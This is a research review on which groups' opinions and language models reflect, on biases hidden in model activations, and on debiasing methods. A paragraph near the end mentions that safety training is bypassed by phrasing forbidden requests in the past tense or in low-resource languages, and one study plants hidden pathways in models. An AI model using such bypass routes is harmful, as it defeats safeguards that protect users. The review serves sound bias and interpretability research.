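The dialect studies measured how models treat the people who write to them. Other researchers have compared models with groups of people to find out whose word choices the models predict best and whose opinions their answers resemble.

### Comparing a model with a survey

Surveys record how people from known groups answered the same multiple-choice questions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave models each question with lettered options and recorded the probability that the model's next token would be each letter. They left out the option to refuse and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 1. They then compared this distribution with the share of a group's members who chose each answer.

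Their measure is the Wasserstein distance W. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves. For ordered options, it equals the sum of the gaps between the two running totals. With N options, the alignment score for a question is

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

and the overall score is the average across questions. A perfect match scores 1. The table shows an invented question with four options and two groups.

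| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | Alignment with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 40% | 40% | 15% | 5% | – |
| Group A | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 0.97 |
| Group B | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.62 |

The running totals for the model and group A differ by 10 points after the first option and are equal after every other option, so W is 0.10. For group B, they differ by 30, 50 and 35 points, so W is 1.15.

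A model that ignored the question and gave each option 25% would score 0.75 with group A and 0.83 with group B. A score of 0.8 can therefore mean very little, and random answers will seem to best represent the group whose opinions are most evenly spread.

### Whose words models predicted best

An early study, *Sociolectal Analysis of Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), compared models with people on missing words instead of opinions. The researchers removed the last word from 3,085 sentences, such as "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to". Half of the people who completed this one wrote "cry", while the model's most likely word was "run". The researchers divided 307 people into 16 groups by age, gender, education and race, and checked how often each of 17 models had a first choice that matched a group's answers.

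A 2021 University of Copenhagen study reported that language models matched young white men best and young non-white men worst. The gap between the best- and worst-matched groups ranged from about 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers guessed that young white men had contributed most to the training data. The evidence is thin, since only 47 participants were non-white and five of the 16 groups had four members or fewer.

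Those models, such as BERT and GPT-2, are now obsolete, but a newer study also found that models match some groups better than others. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) had four models continue Reddit and YouTube texts by people of different socioeconomic status, then compared the continuations with the originals on 94 measures of style. The models adapted only slightly to the writer, and imitated people of higher status better.

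On some measures, chatbots do not write like any group of people. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared four ChatGPT models with 240 people, including native speakers and learners of English at four levels of education. The models' texts differed from the people's on all six measures of vocabulary variety, and two of the newer models, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, differed most. The human groups did not differ from each other.

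### Opinion polls in the United States

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls and compared their answers with those of 60 US groups. Every group's answers were closer to those of the population as a whole than any model's were. The table shows some scores for davinci, an OpenAI base model, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback.

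| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base models matched moderates and people on low incomes best, while OpenAI's tuned models matched liberal, educated and wealthy people best. But text-davinci-003 matched every group in the table worse than davinci did, including liberals, for whom the fit worsened least. The tuned model often gave a single option more than 99% probability, whereas liberals disagree with one another. All nine models matched people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers poorly.

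The base models' apparent resemblance to poorer Americans may not mean much either. Ada, OpenAI's smallest model, had the highest score for every ideological group. It was also the only model that generally did not improve when the prompt described the group to imitate. Nearly random answers would produce both results. In a later study, *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), evenly spread answers to 59 Pew questions about the economy had an average distance of 0.58 from people's answers, which corresponds to an alignment score of about 0.81.

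Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of three recent models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. In one task, called emulation, the model answered interview questions as a member of a group, and another model sorted its replies into the survey's categories. The base models' average distance from the real answers was 0.42 to 0.46, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 for the post-trained models. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. A post-trained model asked to speak as a Republican therefore tends to exaggerate how Republicans differ from other groups.

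In the other task, estimation, the model predicted what percentage of a group would choose each answer. Post-trained models were usually better at this, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest average distance, at 0.27. Post-training seems to preserve a model's information about public opinion, or even make it easier to access, while narrowing the range of people the model can imitate. The survey dates from 2019, so some of the error may reflect real changes in opinion.

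Newer models still imitate survey respondents poorly. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answer eight survey questions as each of 640 fictional Korean personas. The share of personas choosing a given answer differed from the share in the real population by 31 percentage points on average, compared with 30 points for the much older GPT-4.1 mini. With American personas and five Pew questions, GPT-6 Sol was 33 points away. On three of those questions, at least 97% of its personas gave the same answer, which left almost no difference between demographic groups. All six models tested got the direction of demographic differences right in fewer than half of 110 comparisons.

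### Values across countries

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked one of Anthropic's models 2,556 questions from two international surveys. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America, but even these matches were not always close. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

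Naming a country in the prompt moved the model's answers towards those of people in that country, but often too far. By default, the model assigned a probability of 0.8% to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. When the prompt asked how a Russian would answer, this rose to 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russians held that view. Translating the questions did not help. When asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to those of Americans and Canadians than to those of Russians.

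Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, sampled 1,000 answers per question from an OpenAI model and compared them with the World Values Survey, which covered 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and Uruguay and least similar to those of people in countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan. Across 49 nations, similarity to the model fell as cultural distance from the United States rose, with a correlation of −0.70.

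Atari and colleagues think the most likely cause is that people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies wrote most of the training text. A country's similarity to the model also correlated with its wealth (0.85) and the share of its people online (0.69). These correlations fit the explanation but cannot confirm it, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways besides how much their people write online.

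The more recent *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared models using the same survey. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86, and GPT-3.5 had one of the lowest. Newer models may therefore match opinion worldwide better on average, but every model still matched opinion in some countries much better than in others.

### What 211 papers concluded

In *Missing the Margins*, Sen, Lutz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 211 papers, all available online before December 2024, on how well language models represent demographic groups. They classed the conclusions of 29% of the papers as positive, 34% as mixed and 32% as negative. The other 5% drew no conclusion. The table shows how the positive share varied with the population studied.

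| Target population | Papers | Positive conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined | 75 | 45% |
| United States, stated | 54 | 22% |
| United States, implied by the categories used | 34 | 14% |
| Other countries or groups | 39 | 23% |
| Global | 9 | 11% |

These percentages imply that more than half of the positive conclusions came from papers that never defined a target population.

The papers studied gender and race most, but often in little detail. Only 22% of the papers included any gender besides male and female. Among papers with a positive conclusion about race, 47% did not list the racial groups they studied, compared with 9% of those with a negative conclusion. Papers with positive conclusions were also more likely to report only an overall result.

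Sen and colleagues suggest that differences in method explain part of the disagreement. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 predict Americans' votes from a fixed set of answers and reached a positive conclusion. Two other teams tried to replicate the study, also measured the variance of the answers, and reached negative conclusions. Studies that let models answer in their own words tended to find stereotypes that multiple-choice tests missed. Grief-Albert and colleagues add that some researchers tested emulation and others estimation, so their results need not conflict.

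The counts also mix different kinds of success. Sen and colleagues classed a paper as positive if its debiasing method worked, and many of the papers without a target population were about debiasing or similar training. A method can reduce one bias without making a model representative of anyone, so even 29% may overstate the support for representativeness.

### The people who write and rank answers

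The annotators who write example answers for post-training, or rank a model's answers, are a second group of speakers. Developers train the assistant directly on these annotators' judgements, but Ziems and colleagues point out that project managers and clients often choose which values the annotators should prioritise.

Public information about the people who give feedback on language models is incomplete. According to Santurkar and colleagues, the crowdworkers for OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early assistant model, were mainly young, college-educated Southeast Asian and white people, and almost none were over 65. Durmus and colleagues report that the people who gave feedback on Anthropic's model were mostly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census.

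A small majority among raters can have a large effect. Suppose a share s of raters prefers answer A to answer B. A standard reward model learns scores that differ by ln[s / (1 − s)]. Post-training then raises the assistant's expected score, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, the result is

new odds of A = old odds of A × [s / (1 − s)]^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If 60% of raters prefer A, the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. The model then gives A about 98% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred B. This could explain the near-certainty of text-davinci-003.

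The evidence that raters' opinions pass into models is weaker. Santurkar and colleagues found that the views expressed by OpenAI's tuned models leaned towards those of educated Americans and matched those of older people poorly. This pattern resembles the make-up of the InstructGPT workforce, but they caution that OpenAI has not published the data behind its production models. It is also unclear whether young graduates in Southeast Asia share the politics of American liberals.

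Other results count against a simple link between the raters' opinions and the model's. AI21 Labs' tuned model matched much the same groups as the base models did. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of training on human feedback and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. Their raters' demographics roughly matched the US census, yet the model's answer to a question about democracy and the economy was far from the distribution of American answers. Anthropic had also trained that model on written principles, so the feedback was not the only influence. A better test would be to train copies of one base model on rankings from different groups and give each copy the same survey, which neither team did.

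### Whether a model should mirror public opinion

Researchers who use a model to simulate a survey want it to match the population. Sen and colleagues call for models deliberately designed to represent diverse populations. Durmus and colleagues worry that a model that favours some countries' opinions could spread those opinions and make people's views more alike.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* that matching the percentages for each question is not enough to simulate a population. Suppose half of a population wants lower taxes, the other half wants stricter gun laws, and nobody wants both. A model that answered each question independently could match both percentages, but a quarter of its simulated people would want both policies.

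Mirroring a population's opinions is a worse aim for an assistant. If a third of a population believed a false claim about vaccines, a model that matched it would repeat the claim in a third of its answers about it. Santurkar and colleagues warn that a perfect match would also reproduce racist views, and they describe their scores as a way to find failures of representation rather than a target to maximise. *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) tested five models and found that those that represented different cultures better had a higher risk of reproducing discriminatory beliefs.

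Many people would prefer an assistant to stay neutral on contested questions, but neutral answers earn no credit under these scoring methods. Santurkar and colleagues exclude refusals, and when Durmus and colleagues' model chose "Depends on the situation" for the question about sex outside marriage, the answer counted as a mismatch with countries where people took a side. Neutrality also requires deciding which questions are contested. Atari and colleagues point out that societies disagree about what is harmful or offensive, so a rule that seems neutral in one country may look partisan in another.

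Another option is for the assistant to describe the range of views and say how common each one is. This avoids giving one user a liberal answer and the next a conservative one just to get the percentages right. Post-trained models are fairly good at estimating how common each view is, but they do not necessarily describe the range unprompted. Grief-Albert and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which post-trained models under-represented the spread of human views on open questions.

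### Answers that change with the wording

Models often change their answers when the wording or layout of a question changes, but all of these comparisons depend on the answers staying roughly the same. Grief-Albert and colleagues cite several studies in which the order of the options or their letter labels changed models' answers. Sen and colleagues add that researchers assign identities to models in different ways, such as "You are X" or "Imagine yourself to be X", which makes their results harder to compare.

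A model's preference for an option's place in the list can look like an opinion. If a model gives the first option 70% and the other three 10% each, regardless of their content, it will seem to agree strongly when "A great deal" comes first and to disagree strongly when the order is reversed. Averaging over all orders removes the preference but leaves 25% for each option. In the example with two groups, a model with no opinion would still score 0.75 and 0.83.

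People's answers also depend on how a survey phrases its questions, so some instability is normal. The main US findings have held up under some checks. Santurkar and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated their analysis with other prompt formats and shuffled options. Grief-Albert and colleagues avoided the problem in their emulation task by not showing the model any options, and they got similar results when they measured the probabilities of answer letters instead. Free-text answers need a judge, though, and theirs agreed only moderately well with a human expert (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

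## When outputs look fair but internal representations differ

Tests of opinions, dialect and hiring measure a model's answers. When a model treats two groups alike on such a test, training may have removed an association between a group and a trait, or the association may remain in the model's activations without affecting that answer. If it remains, it could still affect answers to questions nobody tested. Gonen and Goldberg found associations hidden in this way in word embeddings. Two later studies, both from 2026, looked for them in instruction-tuned models, one in mortgage lending and the other in career advice and hiring.

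### Mortgage applications that differ only in the name

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. The model could only approve or deny each application.

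Approval rates were almost identical, at 27.27% for white names and 27.13% for Black names. The decision differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name. The model was about equally confident in its decisions for both groups. It also approved more applicants with high credit scores, so it was not answering at random.

The researchers then compared activations at the last token, where the model gives its answer. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for white names from the average for Black names. The length of this difference grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies information about race and suppresses it just before answering. But much of the growth probably occurs because all activations tend to get longer in later layers.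 The difference was about 1% of the length of a typical activation both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked.

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, they multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the activations for 32 approved applicants with white names. In layers 18 to 24, adding 40 times the difference turned nearly all of the approvals into denials. Shifting the activations for applicants with Black names towards those for white names had much less effect, and few denials in either group turned into approvals.

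Steering in late layers also did little, although the difference was largest there. But when the researchers added the layer 46 difference at layer 24, a multiplier of 10 was enough to reverse every approval. They see this as evidence that the late difference carries information about race and is not just noise.

Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B also treated both groups alike, while the difference between names grew through their layers. In Qwen, however, steering had the opposite asymmetry and changed the most decisions for applicants with Black names. Steering made Llama's output incoherent, and the two permitted answers together received less than half of the probability.

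To test what the difference represents, the researchers also paired names from the same racial group as a placebo. These pairs produced much smaller differences, which reversed far fewer approvals. They then searched four of Gemma's layers with sparse autoencoders of about 16,000 features. None of the features that differed most between Black and white names had a recognisable connection to race.

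Tripathy and Buckmann also found ways to make the suppressed bias reappear in the model's decisions.

### A direction for expertise

A difference between a model's representations of two names does not show what the model associates with them. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller therefore started from a trait, expertise. They averaged a model's activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". The difference gives a direction, and a user's expertise score is how far along it the activation at the end of the user's self-description lies.

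They tested two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B on 2,000 questions about 20 occupations. Users who mentioned a relevant occupation generally had higher scores than those who mentioned an unrelated one, as did adults compared with children. Adding the direction to the activations raised the reading level of the answers, and subtracting it lowered the level. The reading level measure was based on sentence length, syllables and uncommon words.

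The models also decided whether to hire candidates for an IT job, using 111 résumés with names that varied by race and gender. The table shows the share of candidates they hired.

| Model | Steered towards novice | No steering | Steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Steering had the largest effect in Llama, yet without steering, the candidates Llama rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it hired. Steering along a direction can therefore change a model's decisions even if the model does not normally base its decisions on that direction.

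Fuentes and Mueller conclude that demographic details shift the expertise score in ways that outputs do not show. Some shifts favour disadvantaged groups. In Gemma 2 9B, scores were higher for users who called themselves Black, Hispanic or low-income, and considerably lower for white men. The researchers count any such shift as bias, because race and income should not affect an estimate of someone's expertise when occupation and education are the same. But a shift in favour of Black users is poor evidence that a model encodes the familiar stereotype without showing it in its outputs.

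The evidence for the shifts by race and gender is also inconsistent. Fuentes and Mueller describe differences by race in the main text, but in the caption of the figure that plots the scores, they report no significant differences by gender or race. For hiring, they write in the main text that internal signals differed between groups although hiring rates did not, but in an appendix they report no significant differences in either. Gemma 2 9B's average expertise scores for Black and white women and men ranged only from 67.0 to 67.3.

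Income had a clearer effect, visible in the outputs. In most occupations, the models wrote at a higher reading level for users who said they had a high income. Gemma 2 9B's expertise scores would predict the reverse, so something other than the expertise direction probably produced this difference.

### Why encoding a group need not be bias

A model has to encode some information about groups to handle ordinary text. It must keep track of a person's gender to choose the right pronoun, and a name's likely origin can help it interpret a mention of a festival or a relative. Tripathy and Buckmann accept that such information may have legitimate uses.

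Finding the information at the last token is more suspicious, since a mortgage decision does not require it, but attention heads bring much of the prompt to that position. Applications that differed only in the county might well show a growing difference too, but the study did not compare them.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against equating encoding with bias. The researchers asked Llama 3 models to pair the words "black" and "white" with other words, such as "revolver" and "wallet". An unbiased model would pair "black" with the negative word about half the time. The 70-billion-parameter base model did so 64.1% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 91.4% of the time. When the researchers asked directly whether the model agreed with such associations, post-training instead reduced agreement from 49.6% to 8.1%.

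Activation patching in the smaller 8-billion-parameter models suggested a reason. In the word-pairing task, the tuned model represented "black" and "white" mainly as colours, while the base model represented them about equally as colours and races. Sun and colleagues then replaced the activations for the two words with activations from a prompt clearly about race, which reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model to treat the words as racial terms reduced them to 42.4%.

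Their explanation is that when the model represents race, it behaves the way post-training taught it to when race comes up. One weakness of the test is that pairing the colour black with something unpleasant is not necessarily a judgement about people. Even so, strengthening a representation of race made the outputs less biased, so an audit that rewarded developers for erasing race from a model's activations could make some outputs more biased.

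### Steering at 40 times the natural difference

The multiplier of 40 is the main weakness of the mortgage study. The natural difference was about 1% of the size of an activation, so multiplying it by 40 moves the activation by about 40% of its size, which is farther than any change of name would move it.

Let y be the natural logarithm of the odds of approval, and μ the average difference between names. For multipliers α that are not too large, the effect of steering is roughly

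y(h + αμ) ≈ y(h) + aα + bα²

where a and b depend on the model and the application. Suppose an applicant starts at y = 1.5, an approval probability of 82%. If a is −0.05 and b is 0, the natural difference lowers the probability by about one percentage point, but 40 times the difference lowers y by 2 and reverses the decision. If a is 0 and b is −0.001, the natural effect is practically nothing, yet a multiplier of 40 lowers y by 1.6, which also reverses the decision. Near-total reversal at 40 is thus compatible with a negligible effect of real names. Apart from zero, the smallest multiplier that Tripathy and Buckmann tried was 5.

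The asymmetry may also arise from the applications themselves. Gemma denied nearly three quarters of them, including many with very low credit scores. If the denied applicants started further from the threshold than the approved ones, reversing a denial would take stronger steering. Qwen showed the opposite asymmetry, which makes it even harder to treat steering results as a measure of prejudice. If they did measure prejudice, they would suggest that the two models hide opposite biases, although neither showed any bias in its decisions.

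The placebo test does not control for the size of the push. Differences between names from the same group were shorter, so multiplying them by the same number gave a weaker push. The test that moved a difference from layer 46 to layer 24 also does not control for size, because the late difference was longer. Random directions of the same length would have been a better control.

Large interventions can also produce the expected answer in a way the model normally wouldn't. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common methods, including adding average differences, often create activations that the model doesn't normally produce. Some of these changes are harmless because they don't affect later layers, but others activate pathways that ordinary text never uses.

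Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models to test how well researchers can detect them. The pathways stayed inactive on every normal test prompt but responded to some interventions. Many interventions produced the expected answer only because of a planted pathway. The distance between an altered activation and natural ones was at best a weak indicator of these cases.

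Liu and Chen's results for unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual neurons behaving unusually. But in Qwen2.5 7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task when they barred a search method from using the directions that normally carry the answer. They also multiplied average differences by no more than 5, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of a multiplier of 40.

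The sparse autoencoder result is weak evidence in either direction. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that information about race may be spread over many features, or that the autoencoder had too few features to isolate it. The autoencoder may also have lost the signal, since its reconstruction is imperfect and the difference between names was only about 1% of the activation. The result also depends on where in the text researchers look. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) describes a search for features that predict patients' race, using autoencoders of similar width on Gemma 2. The search uses each feature's highest value anywhere in a clinical note, so a feature that responds only to one phrase can still count.

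### Associations that reappear in ordinary tasks

Some evidence for hidden bias does not rely on extreme steering. *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, 2026) measured activations and outputs on the same prompts, such as "My friend is a nurse", and found that the professions a model linked most closely to women internally were also those it most often wrote about as female. Earlier studies had found only weak links between internal and output measures, possibly because they used different prompts for each.

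The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on more than 12,000 examples chosen to reduce gender bias. On a scale from −1 (always male) to 1 (always female), the model's score for electricians moved from −0.90 to −0.17. But the internal differences between professions shrank only slightly and stayed larger than those along random directions.

Fine-tuning also reduced bias in short reading exercises for English learners, but not in bedtime stories. This is better evidence of a hidden association than a reversed mortgage decision is, because the bias appeared in response to an ordinary request, without anyone altering the activations. But the model may simply not have learned to apply the fine-tuning examples to stories, since they came from structured bias tests.

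When Bouchouchi and colleagues also removed the gender direction from the original model's activations, their measure of how far professions differed by gender fell from 0.44 to 0.08. Removal avoids multiplying anything by 40, but it can also disrupt the model's handling of gender in general. A model that wrote "he" for everyone would score 0 on this measure. When they asked the fine-tuned model to describe people according to 1950s gender roles, the differences returned, which may show only that the model knew about those roles and followed the instruction.

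Some applications use a model's activations directly instead of its written answers. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that models that process images and text encoded florists, nurses and preschool teachers as female, even though some or most of the models called them male when forced to choose. A search or screening program that compared the activations would inherit the female association, regardless of the model's written answers.

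Researchers also cannot assume that outputs are fair. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) stated the applicant's race instead of implying it with a name, and found that several open models made different loan decisions for Black and white applicants. At low credit scores, Mistral 7B generally offered Black applicants higher interest rates but assigned higher confidence to approving them. A model that passes a bias test using names could still fail one that states race.

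Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, found differences in the hiring decisions of 29 models across 177 occupations. The instruction-tuned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. Base models showed smaller differences, but their choices also depended little on qualifications. By the last layer of Olmo 3 32B, post-training had shifted the internal effect of gender and race towards hiring and that of disability away from it, which roughly matched the outputs. Post-training made several associations more visible in these models, so it does not always hide them.

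The mortgage study cannot show what post-training did to Gemma. The base version approved every application regardless of credit risk, so there was no earlier pattern of decisions for post-training to suppress.

### Telling latent bias from harmless encoding

A more convincing experiment would use differences that occur naturally. Researchers could copy one activation, unscaled, from the application with a Black name into the matching application with a white name. If this lowered the odds of approval even though changing the name itself did not, some other part of the model must normally cancel the effect, which would be direct evidence of suppression. If copying activations had no effect at any layer, the encoded difference would probably be harmless for those applications. Robbani patched group identities this way and found very small effects on survey answers.

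Steering can add evidence if it keeps activations close to natural ones. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method that follows the curved region where a model's activations normally lie, instead of moving away from it in a straight line. Researchers should also compare approvals and denials that start equally far from the threshold, and, as a control, steer along irrelevant differences of the same length, such as those between counties.

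The evidence should also show that the group shifts something relevant to the decision, such as a direction for expertise or creditworthiness, and that the model uses that direction when researchers aren't steering it. Fuentes and Mueller's approach is better suited to this than measuring a difference between names, but Llama's hiring decisions show why researchers need to check whether the model uses the direction on its own.

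The most useful evidence would be a successful prediction. Researchers could measure an association inside several models, predict which models would show bias in new tasks, and then run those tasks. An internal difference that never predicted a difference in treatment would matter little to applicants, even if a strong enough intervention on the model's representations could reverse a decision.

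Tripathy and Buckmann's best reply is that a model may change after an audit. They cite evidence that fine-tuning a model for another purpose can accidentally weaken its safeguards, and a hidden association could then affect the output. This is a good reason to repeat an audit after each change, but it is weaker evidence that the model is already biased, because a developer could train almost any model that distinguishes the names to discriminate between them.

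### Internal tests in audits

Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators combine output tests with internal ones. A supplier might have to show that adding group differences at sensitive layers does not systematically change decisions. This would be hard to apply fairly as a pass-or-fail rule because the result depends on the layer and the multiplier, and a model like Llama 3.1 8B might produce no usable answer.

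Internal tests are more useful for deciding which outputs to examine than for establishing whether anyone received worse treatment. If a model's expertise scores were lower for one group in a particular occupation, an auditor could check whether that group received simpler advice or fewer job offers. Auditors need internal tests more when another program uses the activations directly, since there may be no written answer to check.

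These tests require access to the model's parameters. Cook and Kazinnik point out that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude do not provide this access, so customers can only send text and read the replies. Only the developer, or an auditor with the developer's permission, can test the activations of a closed model. A bank that runs an open model on its own computers can do the tests itself, and Cook and Kazinnik expect banks to prefer such models for privacy and compliance.

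Testing an open model in place of a closed one would be unreliable, because Gemma, Qwen and Llama responded so differently to the same steering experiment. Outside auditors would learn more by testing a wider range of the closed model's outputs, including decisions on applications near the approval threshold, free writing and direct comparisons between applicants.

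## Methods for reducing inherited bias

Developers can try to reduce a bias by changing the training text, the training method, the model's activations, or how an application uses the model. Later changes are usually far cheaper, since adding a sentence to a prompt costs almost nothing compared with repeating pretraining, but they are also easier to undo by accident.

### Changing the training text

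The most direct remedy for under-representation is to collect text from the people who are missing. Researchers have done this on a small scale for African American English. Speakers of the dialect rewrote the roughly 1,200 ReDial questions. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* introduces a larger collection of 17,479 tweets, each with machine translations into Standard American English and back into the dialect. Three native speakers on the research team checked 2,000 of the tweets and their translations. If the tweets average 20 words, the originals contain about 350,000 words, while FineWeb has more than 15 trillion tokens. Collections of this size are useful for testing and post-training, but they barely change a group's share of a pretraining corpus.

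A developer can also use the existing text more often. If a group has a share w of the tokens and the training program draws its text c times as often as the rest, the new share is

w′ = c w / (1 − w + c w)

About 0.03% of FineWeb's documents are labelled African American English. If their share of tokens is the same, the program would have to draw them about 34 times as often for them to reach 1% of tokens. It would also repeat every parody and mislabelled page about 34 times. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that models seldom memorise a text word for word unless it recurs many times, so heavy repetition could make a model more likely to reproduce individual people's posts.

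It is also unclear what share to aim for. Biderman and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants an image model to show women in each profession as often as they appear in US labour statistics. Matching those shares in the training images is not enough, and no known training method reliably produces the desired result.

Developers could redesign filters to keep more of a group's text. In the earlier example, a filter kept 20% of one group's text and 40% of everyone else's, which cut the group's share from 5% to 2.6%. Using a lower cutoff for that group, so that the filter kept 40% of its text too, would restore its share to 5%. But the developer would need a reliable way to recognise the group's writing, and the lower cutoff would let in more spam that resembles it. The filter audits did not involve training models on text filtered this way, so they don't show how much it would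 reduce bias.

Counterfactual augmentation changes the content of the text. A program copies each sentence that mentions a group and swaps the words that identify it. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, give this pair:

- "The female patient should schedule a follow-up. She can call tomorrow."
- "The male patient should schedule a follow-up. He can call tomorrow."

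If 71% of the sentences about nurses use "she" and 29% use "he", adding a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped brings both pronouns to 50%. The swaps need care, because "her" can become "his" or "him", and a swapped sentence about pregnancy may be false. Swapping dialects is harder because it requires rewriting the whole sentence.

*Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that training a Dutch classifier on texts in which one group had been swapped for another slightly improved its accuracy and made it fairer overall. For toxic texts, however, the classifier's output became more sensitive to which group a text mentioned. Swaps written by a language model were in better Dutch than those made by other methods, but training on them did not improve fairness.

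In 2023, the Pythia team tried a one-way version of this method on language models. They repeated the last part of pretraining with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, which lowered the models' scores for gender stereotypes. Biderman and colleagues complain that research on gender bias has not built on this work. Nadkarni and colleagues come close to doing so with pronoun swaps in OLMo 2, which narrowed a gender gap but did not close it.

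### Training a model to treat pairs alike

Counterfactual-fairness fine-tuning also uses matched texts, but trains the model to give the same output for both texts in a pair. Kondapally and colleagues took the ratings that Llama 3.1 8B had given to tweets in Standard American English, such as 4 out of 5 for intelligence, and trained the model to give the same ratings to the African American English versions.

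Fine-tuning reduced the gap between the dialects for only half of the traits, and the gap grew for several others. The results were less consistent when the fine-tuned model rated both versions side by side, possibly because the target ratings came from tweets that the model had seen one at a time. Instructing the original model to be fair sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but its effect varied more with the wording and from run to run.

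Preference training can create differences between groups as well as reduce them. Demir and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 10,000 prompts and answers that never mention people. The model treated groups similarly but was not very helpful. They then trained it with a reward model on pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. Its answers became more helpful, but the differences between groups grew.

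The training method has the language model write several answers to one prompt and makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose the reward model gives a warm answer 3 points and a plain list 2 points when the prompt mentions a woman, and the reverse when it mentions a man. The language model will learn to write warmly to women and send lists to men. Training doesn't correct this difference because it never compares the two prompts.

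One of the researchers' remedies penalises a difference between the average rewards for the two prompts, μ and μ′:

penalty = ½ (μ − μ′)²

A reward model may score all answers higher under one prompt than another. Demir and colleagues found that theirs gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt mentioned a man or a white person. If equally good answers average 5 points for women and 6 for men, the penalty will push the language model to treat women and men differently. Their final version therefore swaps the gendered words in the men's answers and scores those answers under the women's prompt, so that both sets average 5 points. It then does the same with the women's answers under the men's prompt.

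This version scored best when three language models judged the answers for differences in advice, tone and assumptions about ability, and for needless remarks about the person's identity. It also kept most of the gain in helpfulness. Another version gave each answer the average of its rewards under the two prompts, but the model began adding whole paragraphs of irrelevant commentary about race or gender. A different version penalised differences in the next-token probabilities, and the model did well on multiple-choice tests but much worse in longer answers. All the remedies slowed the growth of bias, but none stopped it.

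### The argument against "fix it in post"

Biderman and colleagues argue that AI developers train models on poorly curated data and then look for fine-tuning or a filter that suppresses the resulting bias, without asking why the model learned it.

Their main evidence is that such repairs break easily. Later fine-tuning can undo them, and users can get around a model's safety training by asking for something forbidden in the past tense or in a language with little training text. They also describe how OpenAI responded when its image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO". The company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the images more varied without changing the model.

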